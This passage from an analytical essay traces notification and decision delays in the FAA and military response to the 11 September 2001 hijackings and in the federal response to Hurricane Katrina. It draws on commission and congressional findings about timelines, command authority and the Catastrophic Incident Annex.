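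Colonel Robert Marr, who commanded NEADS, ordered the two Otis pilots to battle stations and telephoned General Larry Arnold in Florida for permission to launch. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". The order went out at 8:46, and American 11 hit the North Tower at 8:46:40. The fighters took off at 8:53 with no target and waited in military airspace off Long Island.

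Counting delivery only as far as take-off, the delays were roughly:

10½ minutes (recognition) + 13 (notification) + 8 (decision) + 7 (delivery) = about 39 minutes.

The plane crashed less than 33 minutes after the first sign of trouble. Notification was the slowest step, even though Boston Center had skipped part of the protocol.

### United 175 and American 77

The times for the next two flights come from the 9/11 Commission.

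| | United 175 | American 77 |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 8:47, transponder code changes | 8:54, plane turns off course |
| FAA staff suspect a hijacking | 8:53 to 8:55 | About 9:21, after first assuming a crash |
| NEADS hears | 9:03, at about the moment of impact | 9:34, but only that the plane is missing |
| Nearest alert fighters | Otis pair in the air from 8:53, with no target | Langley fighters in the air from 9:30, sent after another plane |
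| Impact | 9:03:11, South Tower | 9:37:46, Pentagon |

United 175 had the same controller as American 11. He was searching for American 11 and did not notice for several minutes that United 175's transponder code had changed. When a manager in New York tried to report another hijacking, the regional managers refused to be disturbed, apparently because they were discussing American 11.

Most of the delay with American 77 was in recognizing that it had been hijacked. The controller in Indianapolis did not know about the events in New York. When the plane vanished from his screen at 8:56, he concluded that it had suffered a major failure and was gone, and his center asked an Air Force rescue unit to look for wreckage. FAA radar was still tracking the plane, but for eight minutes the software did not display the echoes to Indianapolis. By the time the echoes reappeared, the plane was flying east,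 and the people still searching for it were looking west, along its planned route. It flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes.

### United 93

United 93 is the hardest case to excuse, because by then everyone knew that hijackers might crash an airliner into a building. A controller at Cleveland Center heard sounds of a struggle at 9:28. At 9:32 a hijacker announced a bomb on board, and by 9:34 FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking.

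At about 9:36 Cleveland Center asked the FAA's command center in Herndon whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United 93, and offered to call a nearby base itself. Staff at Herndon replied that people well above them had to make that decision and were working on it. At 9:46 Herndon told FAA headquarters that the plane was 29 minutes from Washington. Headquarters still hadn't decided whether to request fighters at 9:49, and at 9:53 two senior officials were discussing it. United 93 crashed at 10:03:11. Cleveland's military liaison told NEADS about the hijacking at 10:07, not knowing that the plane had crashed.

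Controllers took at most four minutes to recognise that United 93 had been hijacked, but the FAA took another 35 to notify the military. Nobody got as far as ordering fighters after the plane, so this case has no decision or delivery delay. FAA staff seem to have treated telling the military about the plane and asking for fighters as one act that needed senior approval. But a call to NEADS would not have committed anyone to launching a fighter, let alone firing. If Herndon had accepted Cleveland's offer to contact the military, the military could have learned of the hijacking about half an hour earlier.

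Some FAA officials thought the military already knew about the hijackings. The FAA had opened a conference call at about 9:20 that included the Pentagon's command center. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told the 9/11 Commission that he assumed officers there were listening, as they had in dozens of earlier hijackings, but he did not check. The Pentagon officer on the call said he followed it only now and then because it contained little of value. Ben Sliney, who was running operations at Herndon, also believed the right people had been told, because he thought that telling anyone in the military was enough.

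Meanwhile the Pentagon was holding its own conference call, and the White House was holding a third. Operators tried to add the FAA to the Pentagon's call but had equipment trouble and could not find secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, but he had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions. The Pentagon's command center learned about United 93 at about 10:03 from the White House, which had heard from the Secret Service, which had heard from the FAA. At about 10:07 NORAD's representative on the Pentagon's call still knew of no hijacked plane heading for Washington.

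### Planes that were not there

The false report that American 11 was still flying reached NEADS from Boston Center, which had heard it from FAA headquarters. The commission never found out where it started. NEADS ordered fighters to take off from Langley at 9:24, and three, the alert pair and a spare, were in the air at 9:30. Their commanders wanted them near Baltimore, between the supposed American 11 and Washington. But the order gave no location for the target, and the pilots followed a standard departure plan that sent them east over the Atlantic. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

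Jones points out that all five fighters NEADS launched before United 93 crashed were sent after American 11. The first two took off after American 11 had crashed, and the other three went up more than half an hour later to look for it again, because NEADS mistakenly believed it was still flying. The mistake did help NEADS learn that American 77 was missing too, which it heard only because it called the FAA's Washington Center at 9:34 to ask about American 11 and a manager there mentioned American 77.

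Boston Center's suspicion about Delta 1989 was sensible. Staff noticed that the flight, like both planes that hit the World Trade Center, was a Boeing 767 on a transcontinental route from Boston, and they remembered that the hijacker had said "planes", in the plural. They warned NEADS at 9:41. The Delta pilots never switched off the transponder, and NEADS could follow the plane until it landed.

At 9:48 someone in the White House shelter asked on the Pentagon's call whether there were any other hijacked planes. The officer in charge named the Delta flight, but that report was false. FAA headquarters had known about the hijacking of United 93 for fourteen minutes, yet nobody on the call mentioned it.

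A later false alarm could have been deadly. At about 10:30, officials in the shelter heard that a hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Vice President Dick Cheney gave authority to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### What people did quickly

At 9:25 a manager at Herndon asked FAA headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. Staff at Herndon ordered the stop while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42 they learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney, on his first day in the job, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident, and by 12:16 only military and essential emergency flights were in the air.

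Sliney testified that he believed he had the authority to make his decision, and Belger agreed. Managers at Herndon routinely stopped traffic in parts of the country, and Sliney did the same on a larger scale. General Arnold's decision was less of a breach than his words suggest. He told the 9/11 Commission that he could launch fighters on his own authority and needed permission only to intercept the hijacked plane. So he sent them to airspace where they were already free to fly while NORAD headquarters sought approval for the interception. Of the fast decisions that morning, only Boston Center's direct call to NEADS clearly bypassed the protocol.

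Arnold and Sliney could both reverse their decisions if they were wrong, since a fighter can turn back and a grounded airliner can take off again the next day. Arnold also saved time by launching the fighters before he had permission for the dangerous part of their mission.

Going around the chain of command was riskier when it involved permission to shoot. A Secret Service agent telephoned an Air National Guard general at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to relay instructions that the agent understood to come from Cheney. Pilots who took off from Andrews from 10:42 onward flew "weapons free", meaning that the lead pilot could decide whether to fire. NORAD's pilots over Washington did not have that permission. The commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew that morning about the Andrews fighters and their orders.

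Staff also urged Eberhart to use a Cold War procedure for taking military control of the skies. He had good reason to wait, because the procedure as written required the FAA to switch off navigation aids so that enemy bombers could not use them, and thousands of airliners needed those aids to land. He used it at around 11:00, after his staff had revised it.

Within minutes of the second crash, Boston Center asked Herndon to warn the pilots of every plane in the country to secure their cockpits. The commission found no evidence that anyone at Herndon acted on the request. A commissioner said the request came at 9:16, twelve minutes before the hijackers took United 93. A warning from Herndon might not have saved the flight, because United Airlines sent its own and the pilots received it at 9:24.

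### Could fighters have stopped the planes?

Eberhart testified that the military could have shot down the airliners if the FAA had reported each hijacking as soon as it knew. This is hard to believe for American 11. If the controller had called NEADS at 8:24:38 and Marr had launched the Otis fighters at once, they would still have needed seven minutes to take off, and their base was 153 miles from New York. Later that morning they flew the last 115 miles or so to Manhattan in twelve minutes. At that speed they would have arrived at about 8:48, a minute after the crash.

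The fighter pilots could perhaps have flown faster, but they would still have had to find a plane with no transponder signal, and someone would have had to order them to shoot it down, killing everyone on board. Before 8:46 nobody had a good reason to give that order. Eberhart said the military would want to see a hostile act first, because a hijacked plane in level flight might still be on its way to land.

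The timing was not much better for American 77. At about 9:21, FAA staff began to fear that it had been hijacked, the same minute the false report reached NEADS. An accurate warning then would probably have put the Langley fighters in the air at about 9:30, as the false one did. NEADS might have sent them in the right direction, but they would have had less than eight minutes to intercept the plane.

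United 93 was the hijacked plane the military had the best chance of stopping. The 9/11 Commission estimated that it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. NEADS heard about it at 10:07, so if it had still been flying, the military would have had six to sixteen minutes to find it, get permission and fire. If Cleveland's controllers had called NEADS at 9:36, the military would have had 37 to 47 minutes, and the controllers could have given the plane's position for most of that time.

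The remaining obstacle was getting permission to shoot down an airliner. Before the attacks, officials understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could give that order. At 9:36 President Bush was in a motorcade in Florida. After the Pentagon was hit, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld went outside to help with the rescue. Vice President Dick Cheney did not reach the conference room in the White House shelter until shortly before 10:00. Some time between 10:10 and 10:15, he authorised fighters to engage a plane that officials believed was approaching. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. Cheney said that Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call, but the 9/11 Commission found no written record of that call. Bush confirmed the order in a call that began at 10:18.

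NEADS received the shootdown authority at 10:31 in a message on an internal chat system. Marr and his officers did not pass it to the pilots because they were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should act on it. The Langley pilots had orders only to identify aircraft, and nobody had told them that the threat came from hijacked airliners. Their lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning and thought of a Russian missile.

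An earlier warning would probably have led to an earlier request, so the authority could have reached NEADS before 10:31. It arrived 29 minutes after the shelter began receiving reports of an approaching plane at 10:02. If the same process had started at 9:36, NEADS would have had permission by about 10:05, before the plane could have reached Washington. This is a rough guess, and it assumes that the leaders were as easy to reach at 9:36 as they were after 10:00, which is not true.

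Arnold said he would have given the order himself, "God help me", under emergency powers. The commission thought it unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have fired without orders from their superiors. Eberhart said the commanders had worried just as much about shooting down the wrong airliner. So faster notice could have allowed the military to intercept United 93, but it would still have needed a clear order that its pilots understood.

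### How the official account went wrong

For almost three years the government gave a false account of the morning. In May 2003 NORAD officials wrongly testified that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24, and that the Langley fighters had taken off in response to one or both flights. On that timeline, the military would have had 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 minutes to respond to American 77. No official timeline mentioned the phantom American 11. The false account made the military look slow and hid how little the FAA had told it.

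When commissioners asked in 2003 whether tapes of the calls existed, Arnold and another general said they knew of none. The commission's staff later found recordings at NEADS, which showed which plane the officers had been talking about when they launched the Langley fighters. "I was wrong", Arnold told the 9/11 Commission in June 2004. Jamie Gorelick, a commissioner, pointed out that the military's written logs had contained the same information.

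The commission's staff asked inspectors general to find out whether anyone had lied. In *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*, Zinser (2006), the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, traced the FAA's 9:24 error to an executive who had misread a NEADS log a week after the attacks. The entry recorded a hijacked American Airlines plane by its tail number. The executive assumed without checking that it was American 77, but it was the phantom American 11. The FAA repeated the mistake on its website in 2002 and in its evidence to the commission in 2003.

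Zinser found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly made false statements. But the agency had also told the commission that an Air Force liaison joined its conference call "immediately" after the first crash. In fact, she joined only after the Pentagon was hit. Three executives learned of this error soon afterwards and did not correct it. Zinser recommended that the FAA consider disciplining the two who still worked there.

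After the attacks, the FAA set up direct lines from its control centers to NORAD and a permanently open telephone line for the agencies that protect US airspace. It also told controllers to report even small irregularities at once. These changes made it easier to report a suspicious plane to the military, but some managers still did not know whether they could ask the military to act.

In 2004, a few weeks before he testified, Sliney was managing a radar facility in New York when an unidentified plane approached the city at 300 knots. His staff reported it, and NORAD quickly called to ask whether he was requesting fighters. He did not know whether he was allowed to. Officials on the open line took several minutes to agree that he was, and by then the plane, which was on a civilian photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

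## Hurricane Katrina: why Washington was late to see and declare a catastrophe

Before Hurricane Katrina, officials had more than two days' warning of a disaster they had already rehearsed, whereas on 11 September 2001 the military had less than two hours to respond to an attack that nobody had planned for. The storm came ashore at 6:10 a.m. on Monday 29 August 2005 (Central Time throughout, an hour behind Washington), and New Orleans's levees were failing within about two hours. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, went to bed that night believing the levees had held, and he never invoked the part of the national response plan that dealt with catastrophes.

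### What officials knew beforehand

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and the levees that keep water out can also hold it in. In 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for the city but turned away at the last moment. Louisiana officials then began seeking federal help with a plan. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes how slowly they got it. The state asked FEMA for money in August 2000, but FEMA did not answer at the time. Preliminary work began in 2001 but kept stalling, partly because FEMA moved staff to homeland security. FEMA did not pay for the plan itself until 2004.

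The Hurricane Pam exercise ran for eight days in July 2004. More than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies worked through the effects of an imaginary, slow-moving hurricane of Category 3 on a five-point scale. According to the Select Committee, the hurricane in the scenario flooded 75 percent of New Orleans to a depth of up to 20 feet and killed 60,000 people. The Senate chapter puts the deaths at 67,000. Because the planners had only six weeks to prepare, they held the exercise first and drafted the plan from it, reversing the usual order.

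They never finished the plan. A follow-up session set for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. FEMA officials blamed "DHS taxes", the money their new parent department took from their budget. Louisiana could have paid for the travel, but did not. The contractor delivered a draft of the transport section on 27 August 2005, two days before Katrina struck.

By then forecasters had moved the storm's likely track to New Orleans. The Select Committee wrote that 56 hours before landfall, at about ten on Friday night, there was an "extremely high probability" of a disaster on the scale of the Pam exercise. This seems slightly overstated, because the forecasts covered only the storm's path and strength, and the estimates of flooding and deaths came from the exercise. On Sunday Max Mayfield, the director of the National Hurricane Center, told officials that no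 model could predict with confidence whether water would top the levees, but he called the possibility a "very, very grave concern".

The warnings before landfall were enough for officials to start preparing, even without certainty. On Saturday morning, FEMA predicted in its slides that Katrina would be worse than Pam, and a senior FEMA official e-mailed colleagues that if this was the New Orleans scenario, "we are already way behind". On Sunday 28 August, DHS's modelling centre reported that any storm of Category 4 or above would probably cause severe flooding or break levees, leaving the city under water for weeks or months. The White House had this report a few hours before landfall.

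Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by the time it arrived. The flooding still covered slightly more of the city than in the exercise, but far fewer people died, no doubt partly because so many had left.

### The Secretary's four decisions

The 2002 law that created DHS put more than 20 agencies, including FEMA, into one department. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework* explains that the law also required a single national emergency plan. The *National Response Plan* (2004) took full effect in April 2005, four months before Katrina. According to *Failures in National Response Plan*, another of the Senate chapters, the plan ran to more than 400 pages and officials had practised it in only one large exercise. DHS's inspector general found that this exercise had revealed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of the plan at every level of government.

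The plan left four important decisions to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

| Decision | What it would set in motion | When Chertoff took it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident of national significance | The plan's arrangements for coordinating federal agencies | Tuesday 30 August, though it had taken effect automatically on Saturday 27 August |
| Convene the Interagency Incident Management Group | Senior officials from the main agencies would forecast needs several days ahead and advise the Secretary and the president | Tuesday 30 August, 11:30 a.m. |
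| Name a principal federal official | One person on the ground would coordinate the federal effort for the Secretary | Tuesday 30 August, in the evening |
| Invoke the Catastrophic Incident Annex | Agencies would send help towards the disaster without waiting for states to ask | Never |

The two congressional committees disagree about the first decision. The Select Committee thought Chertoff should have made the declaration by Saturday. But under the plan, an emergency declaration by the president automatically had the same effect, and President Bush issued one for Louisiana that day. Chertoff testified that his own later declaration was unnecessary. His declaration caused no delay, but it suggests that his office did not know the plan well. The official who led the plan's drafting said that someone in the office had added the declaration to a memo about a different decision, and that the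 staff seemed not to realise their mistake until he explained it.

The interagency group met roughly 36 hours after landfall, according to the Select Committee, though if it started at 11:30 on Tuesday morning, the gap was about 29 hours. White House officials had pressed for a meeting over the weekend, but the group's director and the head of DHS's operations center twice decided existing arrangements were good enough. The Select Committee thought planning for the city's evacuation might have started three days sooner if the group had met earlier. *Federal Preparations*, the Senate chapter on the days before landfall, presents this benefit as less certain. One witness called the group the "bright idea brigade", and FEMA's representative on it said it had hindered the response by meddling in details.

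Naming a principal federal official earlier might not have helped much either, because the plan gave that person no power to direct other federal officials. Chertoff chose Michael Brown, FEMA's director, who had not taken the required training and thought the idea of the post "silly". Brown also kept his FEMA job, although the plan required the official to give up other duties.

### What the annex could have done

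The Catastrophic Incident Annex reversed the usual rule that federal agencies wait for a state to request help. Once the Secretary invoked it, agencies would begin moving medical teams, rescue teams and supplies unless someone could credibly show that they were not needed. Agencies were to act without a complete picture of the damage, because one might not be available for 48 hours or more.

The National Response Plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex had several weaknesses. Supplies and teams that reached a federal staging area had to stay there until state or local commanders asked for them. The annex also depended on a supplement listing, hour by hour, what each agency would send. The drafters had finished 99 percent of the supplement by late 2004, and every agency involved approved it except the Defense Department, which objected to a related agreement on paying for some medical care in a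 public health emergency. The departments signed that agreement around 6 September 2005, eight days after Katrina's landfall. The Select Committee also found that the annex as written would have delayed active-duty troops.

The annex might have been most useful as a signal to federal staff, who were used to waiting for requests and worried that sending help unasked would waste millions of dollars or take supplies from other places. By invoking it, Chertoff would have told them to accept that risk. On the Saturday before landfall, a former White House planner who had worked on the supplement e-mailed a FEMA official to ask whether anyone was talking about using it, since "this might be the time". The official replied that he had heard no such discussion.

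### What happened to the levee reports

At 8:14 on Monday morning the National Weather Service's New Orleans office reported a break in the levee along the Industrial Canal. The Homeland Security Operations Center in Washington was responsible for collecting such news for Chertoff and the White House. The Weather Service's parent agency had a desk there, but the center's staff apparently never obtained the report.

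The Senate chapter *Lack of Situational Awareness* shows that many other reports did reach the center. At 9:00 a DHS adviser in New Orleans e-mailed that people were trapped in attics and that the flooding was "worsening every minute". At 10:41 a Transportation Security Administration briefing repeated the Weather Service's report of the broken levee. The Coast Guard reported a breach at 12:51, and at 1:14 a DHS adviser passed on a fire department report of another, on the 17th Street Canal. A Weather Service bulletin at 4:00 described both breaches and said much of downtown was under water.

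At 5:00 p.m. the center issued its regular evening report, which stated that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached", though an assessment was still pending. The only source the Senate investigators found for this was a remark by Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, on a video conference that began at 11 a.m. She had said she thought the levees had not broken but that this could change.

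The center's timetable may be part of the explanation. FEMA had to send its material three hours before each regular report, and FEMA's staff had to submit theirs two hours before that. So FEMA's contribution to the 5:00 report described the situation at noon or earlier, not long after Blanco spoke. But the timetable doesn't explain why the center ignored the breach reports it had received directly.

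Matthew Broderick, the center's director, admitted that it had no plan for gathering information about Katrina, although it made such plans for the Super Bowl. Neither he nor his deputy knew that two DHS advisers in Louisiana were sending reports. The center's staff were wary of relying on the news media, but pictures of people in New Orleans drinking beer in the streets reassured Broderick.

That evening the center e-mailed three much more accurate bulletins, at 6:35, 9:30 and 10:47. Chertoff did not use e-mail, and nobody checked that senior officials had read them. Nearly all the DHS witnesses said they did not know about the broken levees or the catastrophic flooding until Tuesday morning. They also tended to trust the regular reports more than the bulletins, so the mistaken 5:00 report probably made the later bulletins easier to dismiss.

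### "Just Marty's observation"

The 9:30 bulletin came from Marty Bahamonde, a public affairs officer and the only FEMA official in New Orleans. He had heard about the 17th Street breach at about 11 that morning and saw it from a Coast Guard helicopter in the early evening. The Coast Guard took him up partly because its officers believed he had a direct line to the White House and could get word to Washington faster than they could.

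At about 7 p.m. Bahamonde called Brown and described what he had seen. Brown said he would call the White House, and later testified that he did. He didn't call Chertoff, his superior, because "it would have wasted my time". Bahamonde's account reached the White House in writing at 11:02 p.m., an hour and a half after the time on the center's bulletin. It described a breach a quarter of a mile long and flooding across up to three-quarters of the city.

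White House staff did not consider the breach confirmed until the center's next regular report, at 6 a.m. Washington time on Tuesday. The Select Committee counted eleven hours between Bahamonde's call and this confirmation, but it seems to have mixed two time zones, and the real gap was about ten hours.

Ken Rapuano, the president's deputy homeland security adviser, told the committee that the report was "just Marty's observation" and that a breach is hard to tell from water flowing over the top of a levee. An earlier report from the Army Corps of Engineers had not confirmed any breach. In its own account of the storm, the White House added that observers often confused the two and that communications across the region had collapsed. It also said that officials expected some water to come over the levees, and that the city's defences divided it into four main basins, so a single breach need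 not have flooded all of it.

The difference between overtopping and a breach matters because water stops flowing over a levee when the surge falls, but it flows through a breach until the water in the city is level with the lake. That was a good reason to check Bahamonde's report at once. Checking would have been fairly easy, because the Coast Guard had nine helicopters over New Orleans that evening and a larger aircraft could relay their messages to almost anywhere in the country. Whatever the cause of the flooding, most of the city was under water and the remaining residents would have to leave.

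Rapuano also said that confirmation "would not have changed anything", since search and rescue was already fully under way. The Select Committee disagreed. The federal government did not decide to get buses for an evacuation until Tuesday, when an official at the Superdome saw the water arriving.

The White House accepted that the levees had broken about 21 hours after the Weather Service first reported it. People in Louisiana had recognised the breaches early, so much of the delay was in notifying Washington. The rest was in recognition, because staff in Washington did not notice or believe accurate reports they had received.

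### Did Katrina give too much warning?

Chertoff still did not invoke the annex on Tuesday, when the flooding was no longer in doubt. DHS later argued that the annex was only for events with so little warning that there was no time to ask a state what it needed. Katrina had given several days' notice, and FEMA had used that time to place more supplies in and near the region than in any earlier operation. The Select Committee counted more than 11 million litres of water and almost 6 million meals. On Sunday Brown had asked Colonel Jeff Smith, a senior Louisiana emergency official, whether the state had any unmet needs, and Smith said no. Smith later said the "biggest single failure" of the federal response was that DHS did not recognise the catastrophe and use the annex.

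The annex gives DHS only limited support. It says that a catastrophe "may occur with little or no warning", which does not exclude one that forecasters see coming. It also covers major natural hazards and provides for a federal response "in anticipation of or following" a catastrophic incident. DHS could point to the unissued supplement, which said it was for "no-notice" or "short-notice" events, but the supplement did not define these terms and its schedule referred specifically to hurricanes.

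DHS might have had a better case for waiting until the storm had struck. Under the annex, the department had to "establish that a catastrophic incident has occurred", and could suspend the normal rules on requests in the "immediate aftermath". A cautious official could have read this wording as a reason not to invoke the annex on Saturday. That argument no longer held once the city had flooded, because the annex required the Secretary to act "immediately" on recognising a disaster with mass casualties or a mass evacuation.

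David Walker, the head of the Government Accountability Office, told the Senate committee that being less proactive about a disaster because it was known in advance "just defies common sense". A later version of the annex, the *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008), says it is "primarily designed" for events with little or no notice, but that agencies may also send resources ahead of a forecast catastrophe, such as a major hurricane. The new wording kept DHS's view of the annex's main purpose but contradicted the conclusion DHS had drawn from it.

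### The extra layer, or the people in it?

The Select Committee pointed out that the creation of DHS and the new plan had put "an additional layer" of authority between the president and FEMA. Brown thought this layer was unnecessary. The plan gave the four decisions to Chertoff, who had been in office for less than seven months and told Congress that he was not a hurricane expert. FEMA's information reached him through the operations center, with its built-in lag. FEMA had also lost some of its grant programmes to other parts of DHS, which weakened its ties with state and local officials.

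The DHS layer did not stop Brown from reaching the White House. He said he spoke to officials there at least 30 times over the weekend before landfall and had no trouble getting through to the president. The federal response had also been slow after Hurricanes Hugo in 1989 and Andrew in 1992, before DHS existed. The Coast Guard, which was also part of DHS, prepared well and rescued more than 33,000 people. But it had rehearsed its own hurricane plans thoroughly and did not wait for requests, so it depended much less on Secretary Chertoff's decisions than FEMA did.

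The Senate committee put more of the blame on individuals. Its *Overview* of findings concluded that Brown lacked the leadership skills for his job and had "willfully failed to communicate" with Chertoff. It also criticised Chertoff for asking only general questions and accepting the reassuring answers. On the Saturday before landfall, Chertoff was at home working on other matters, and his only known involvement with Katrina that day was a briefing on FEMA's conference call. He replied that he had relied on people with long experience of hurricanes, and that state officials had said they were satisfied. He saw his job as giving strategic guidance, not being a "hurricane operator".

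Lieberman and colleagues also blamed the White House in their additional views in the report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. They said it had long known that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe. Brown, FEMA's director, testified that on the Sunday before landfall he complained to the White House deputy chief of staff that he had never been allowed to do the planning such a storm required. If so, the White House heard this directly from him, and the extra layer between them cannot explain its failure to act.

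Personal failures seem to explain more of the delay that weekend and on Monday night than the structure does. Brown could have called Chertoff, and Chertoff could have asked harder questions, without any change in the law. The structure made their failures more damaging, because only Chertoff, as Secretary, or someone he designated could invoke the annex, and Brown went around him to the White House.

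Another argument for placing the DHS secretary above the head of FEMA is that a cabinet secretary has more influence over other departments. Walker said that "hierarchy is real". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs recommended a stronger emergency authority inside DHS. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the department but made its head the president's principal adviser on emergency management.

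## Hurricane Katrina: how requests, transport and command were handled

By the morning of Tuesday 30 August 2005, senior officials in Washington knew that New Orleans had flooded. Thousands of people had taken shelter in the Superdome, a stadium in the city, but buses did not arrive there in large numbers until Thursday. Because Chertoff never invoked the Catastrophic Incident Annex, most federal agencies followed their usual rule of waiting for the states to ask for help.

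### How a request becomes help

The Stafford Act of 1988 sets the rules for federal disaster aid. A governor whose state cannot cope asks the president to declare an emergency or a major disaster, and if the president agrees, FEMA coordinates the federal response. Suppose a Louisiana parish, the equivalent of a county, then runs out of drinking water. Parish officials ask the state's emergency office for some. If the state has none to spare, it sends FEMA a written request. FEMA can draw on its own stocks or issue a mission assignment, which is an order to another federal agency to do a specific job, usually at FEMA's expense. That agency orders its own staff or a contractor to do the work.

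Emergency managers call it a pull response when federal agencies wait for requests before sending help, and a push response when they send it without waiting. Pull suits most disasters because local officials usually know best what they need, and a single queue of requests makes it less likely that two agencies will send generators to the same hospital. States also pay part of the bill for much of the aid, which discourages them from asking for too much.

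In a catastrophe, the places in greatest need are often the least able to ask for help. To request it, someone local has to survey the damage, work out what is missing and get a message to the state. Katrina crippled 38 emergency call centers and knocked out more than 3 million telephone lines, according to *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the White House's review. A parish with no working telephones may send fewer requests than one with a few fallen trees, so an official who judges need by counting requests can send help to the wrong place.

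The Select Committee found that state and local officials made some requests for specific supplies during conference calls, but FEMA staff did not act on them because they assumed written requests would follow.

Federal steps could also take days. FEMA did not approach the Defense Department about taking over the delivery of supplies until Thursday 1 September. A colonel replied that the request had to go to Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. Rumsfeld supported it on Friday, and one of his officials approved the orders on Saturday. Two days is not very long to approve such a large operation, but FEMA had waited until three days after landfall to ask. The two departments then negotiated seven more assignments, and finished about a week after landfall.

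### Andrew and Iniki

Hurricane Andrew wrecked much of south Florida in August 1992, and federal help was slow to arrive. Less than three weeks later, Hurricane Iniki devastated the Hawaiian island of Kauai, and FEMA sent supplies before local officials asked for them. According to the Select Committee, the Government Accountability Office compared the two responses in 1993 and judged the one to Iniki more effective. FEMA had no plan for such a "push" response in Hawaii, so its staff improvised one.

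The comparison is not quite fair, because Kauai had only about 50,000 people and FEMA had just been through weeks of criticism over Andrew. But Iniki shows that FEMA could push supplies under the law in 1992. A push response also does not require the federal government to take over from a state, though federal officials still have to tell the state what they are sending.

FEMA placed supplies nearby before Katrina, but a push also requires someone to decide to send them on.

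During Katrina, some officials made that decision for themselves. Bill Carwile, who ran FEMA's operation in Mississippi, had worked closely with Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, during the hurricanes of 2004. On Tuesday Fugate e-mailed that Florida was sending search teams and that the paperwork could follow. Early on Thursday he wrote that he was buying water and ice for coastal Mississippi. He was unsure whether he had a formal mission to do so, but said he would continue until someone told him to stop. Carwile replied, "You are doing the right thing", and asked for food, police officers and body bags.

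In Louisiana, FEMA staff flew food and water to people stranded on high ground and hired more than 100 ambulances, all without a request from the state. Officials could therefore push aid without an order from Chertoff, but each had to decide whether to take the risk. Carwile and Fugate could decide quickly because they already trusted each other.

### Buses for the Superdome

The Senate committee and the Select Committee between them recorded how the request for buses moved through the system.

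| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 29 August | Louisiana asks for buses. Brown says that FEMA is sending 500 |
| Tuesday 30 August | Phil Parr, a FEMA official at the Superdome, sees the water arriving and asks for hundreds of buses. Governor Blanco's staff start looking for their own, and she asks the military to help with the evacuation |
| Very early on Wednesday 31 August | FEMA tells the Department of Transportation to send buses |
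| Wednesday morning | Parr and the Louisiana National Guard finish a plan to empty the Superdome, but General Russel Honoré, who commands the active-duty troops, goes ahead with a different one |
| Wednesday evening | The first buses reach New Orleans |
| Thursday 1 September | Buses arrive in large numbers |

FEMA took about a day and a half to turn the state's request into an order, and the buses took at least another day to arrive in large numbers. The Select Committee described Parr's request on Tuesday as the first federal decision to get buses, so no federal effort to get them seems to have been under way when Brown promised them on Monday. The promise may have made things worse, since a governor who believes 500 buses are coming has less reason to look for others.

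The second part of the delay was avoidable too. FEMA could have hired buses over the weekend and parked them outside the storm's path, as it did with food and water. If the levees had held, FEMA would have wasted some money on idle buses.

Parr later said that Honoré's plan kept people in the Superdome for 24 hours longer than his own would have. His figure deserves some caution because his plan was never carried out. But the Select Committee agreed that the rival plans duplicated work and delayed the evacuation. Blanco had taken her request directly to the military, bypassing the joint command that was supposed to handle such requests, and FEMA did not know.

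The city and the state could also have reduced the number of people who needed buses. Mayor Ray Nagin did not order a mandatory evacuation until Sunday morning, less than a day before landfall, although forecasters had moved the storm's likely track to New Orleans on Friday. President Bush called Blanco on Sunday morning to urge an evacuation. The state managed traffic well by opening both sides of the main highways to outbound cars, and more than a million people left the region.

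An earlier evacuation order would have persuaded more people to drive away, but it would not have provided transport for people without cars. The Senate committee found that the city's plan included a promise of transport for those who needed it but no arrangements to provide it. Louisiana's transportation department was responsible for finding vehicles in an emergency but had done nothing to prepare. Many of the city's own buses were parked in lots that flooded.

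### Who was in command

Chertoff called Brown, the principal federal official, his "battlefield commander", although the post gave Brown no power to command. Under the Stafford Act, the power to spend federal disaster money and assign work to other agencies belongs to the federal coordinating officer whom the president appoints for each affected state. Chertoff replaced Brown with Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, who also lacked these powers. According to the Select Committee, DHS took almost two weeks to recognise this and also make Allen the coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. The change prompted Carwile, one of FEMA's most respected officers, to resign.

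Even a coordinating officer could not give orders to a department as large as Defense. Only the president could, so the committee thought the response might have been faster if Bush had been involved earlier.

The president and the governor also disagreed about who should command the troops. The National Guard normally reports to its state's governor, and active-duty forces report to the president. Brown testified that he suggested a federal takeover of the Louisiana Guard and that Blanco rejected it. Late on Friday 2 September, the White House offered her a compromise in which one officer would command both forces, reporting to her for the Guard and to the president for the active-duty troops, but she refused it the next day.

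Guard soldiers can do police work while under a governor's control, which is one good reason to keep them there. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from police work, and it applies to Guard soldiers once the president takes control of them. This was a stronger argument against a federal takeover than against the compromise, which would have left the Guard under state authority.

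Bush might have been able to overrule Blanco under the Insurrection Act, an 1807 law that lets a president use troops inside the country, sometimes without a governor's consent. Officials debated this during the week and decided against it. Congress had meant the act for rebellions and serious breakdowns of law, and it was doubtful whether looting after a flood qualified. On Saturday Bush ordered about 7,000 active-duty troops to the region under their own commander.

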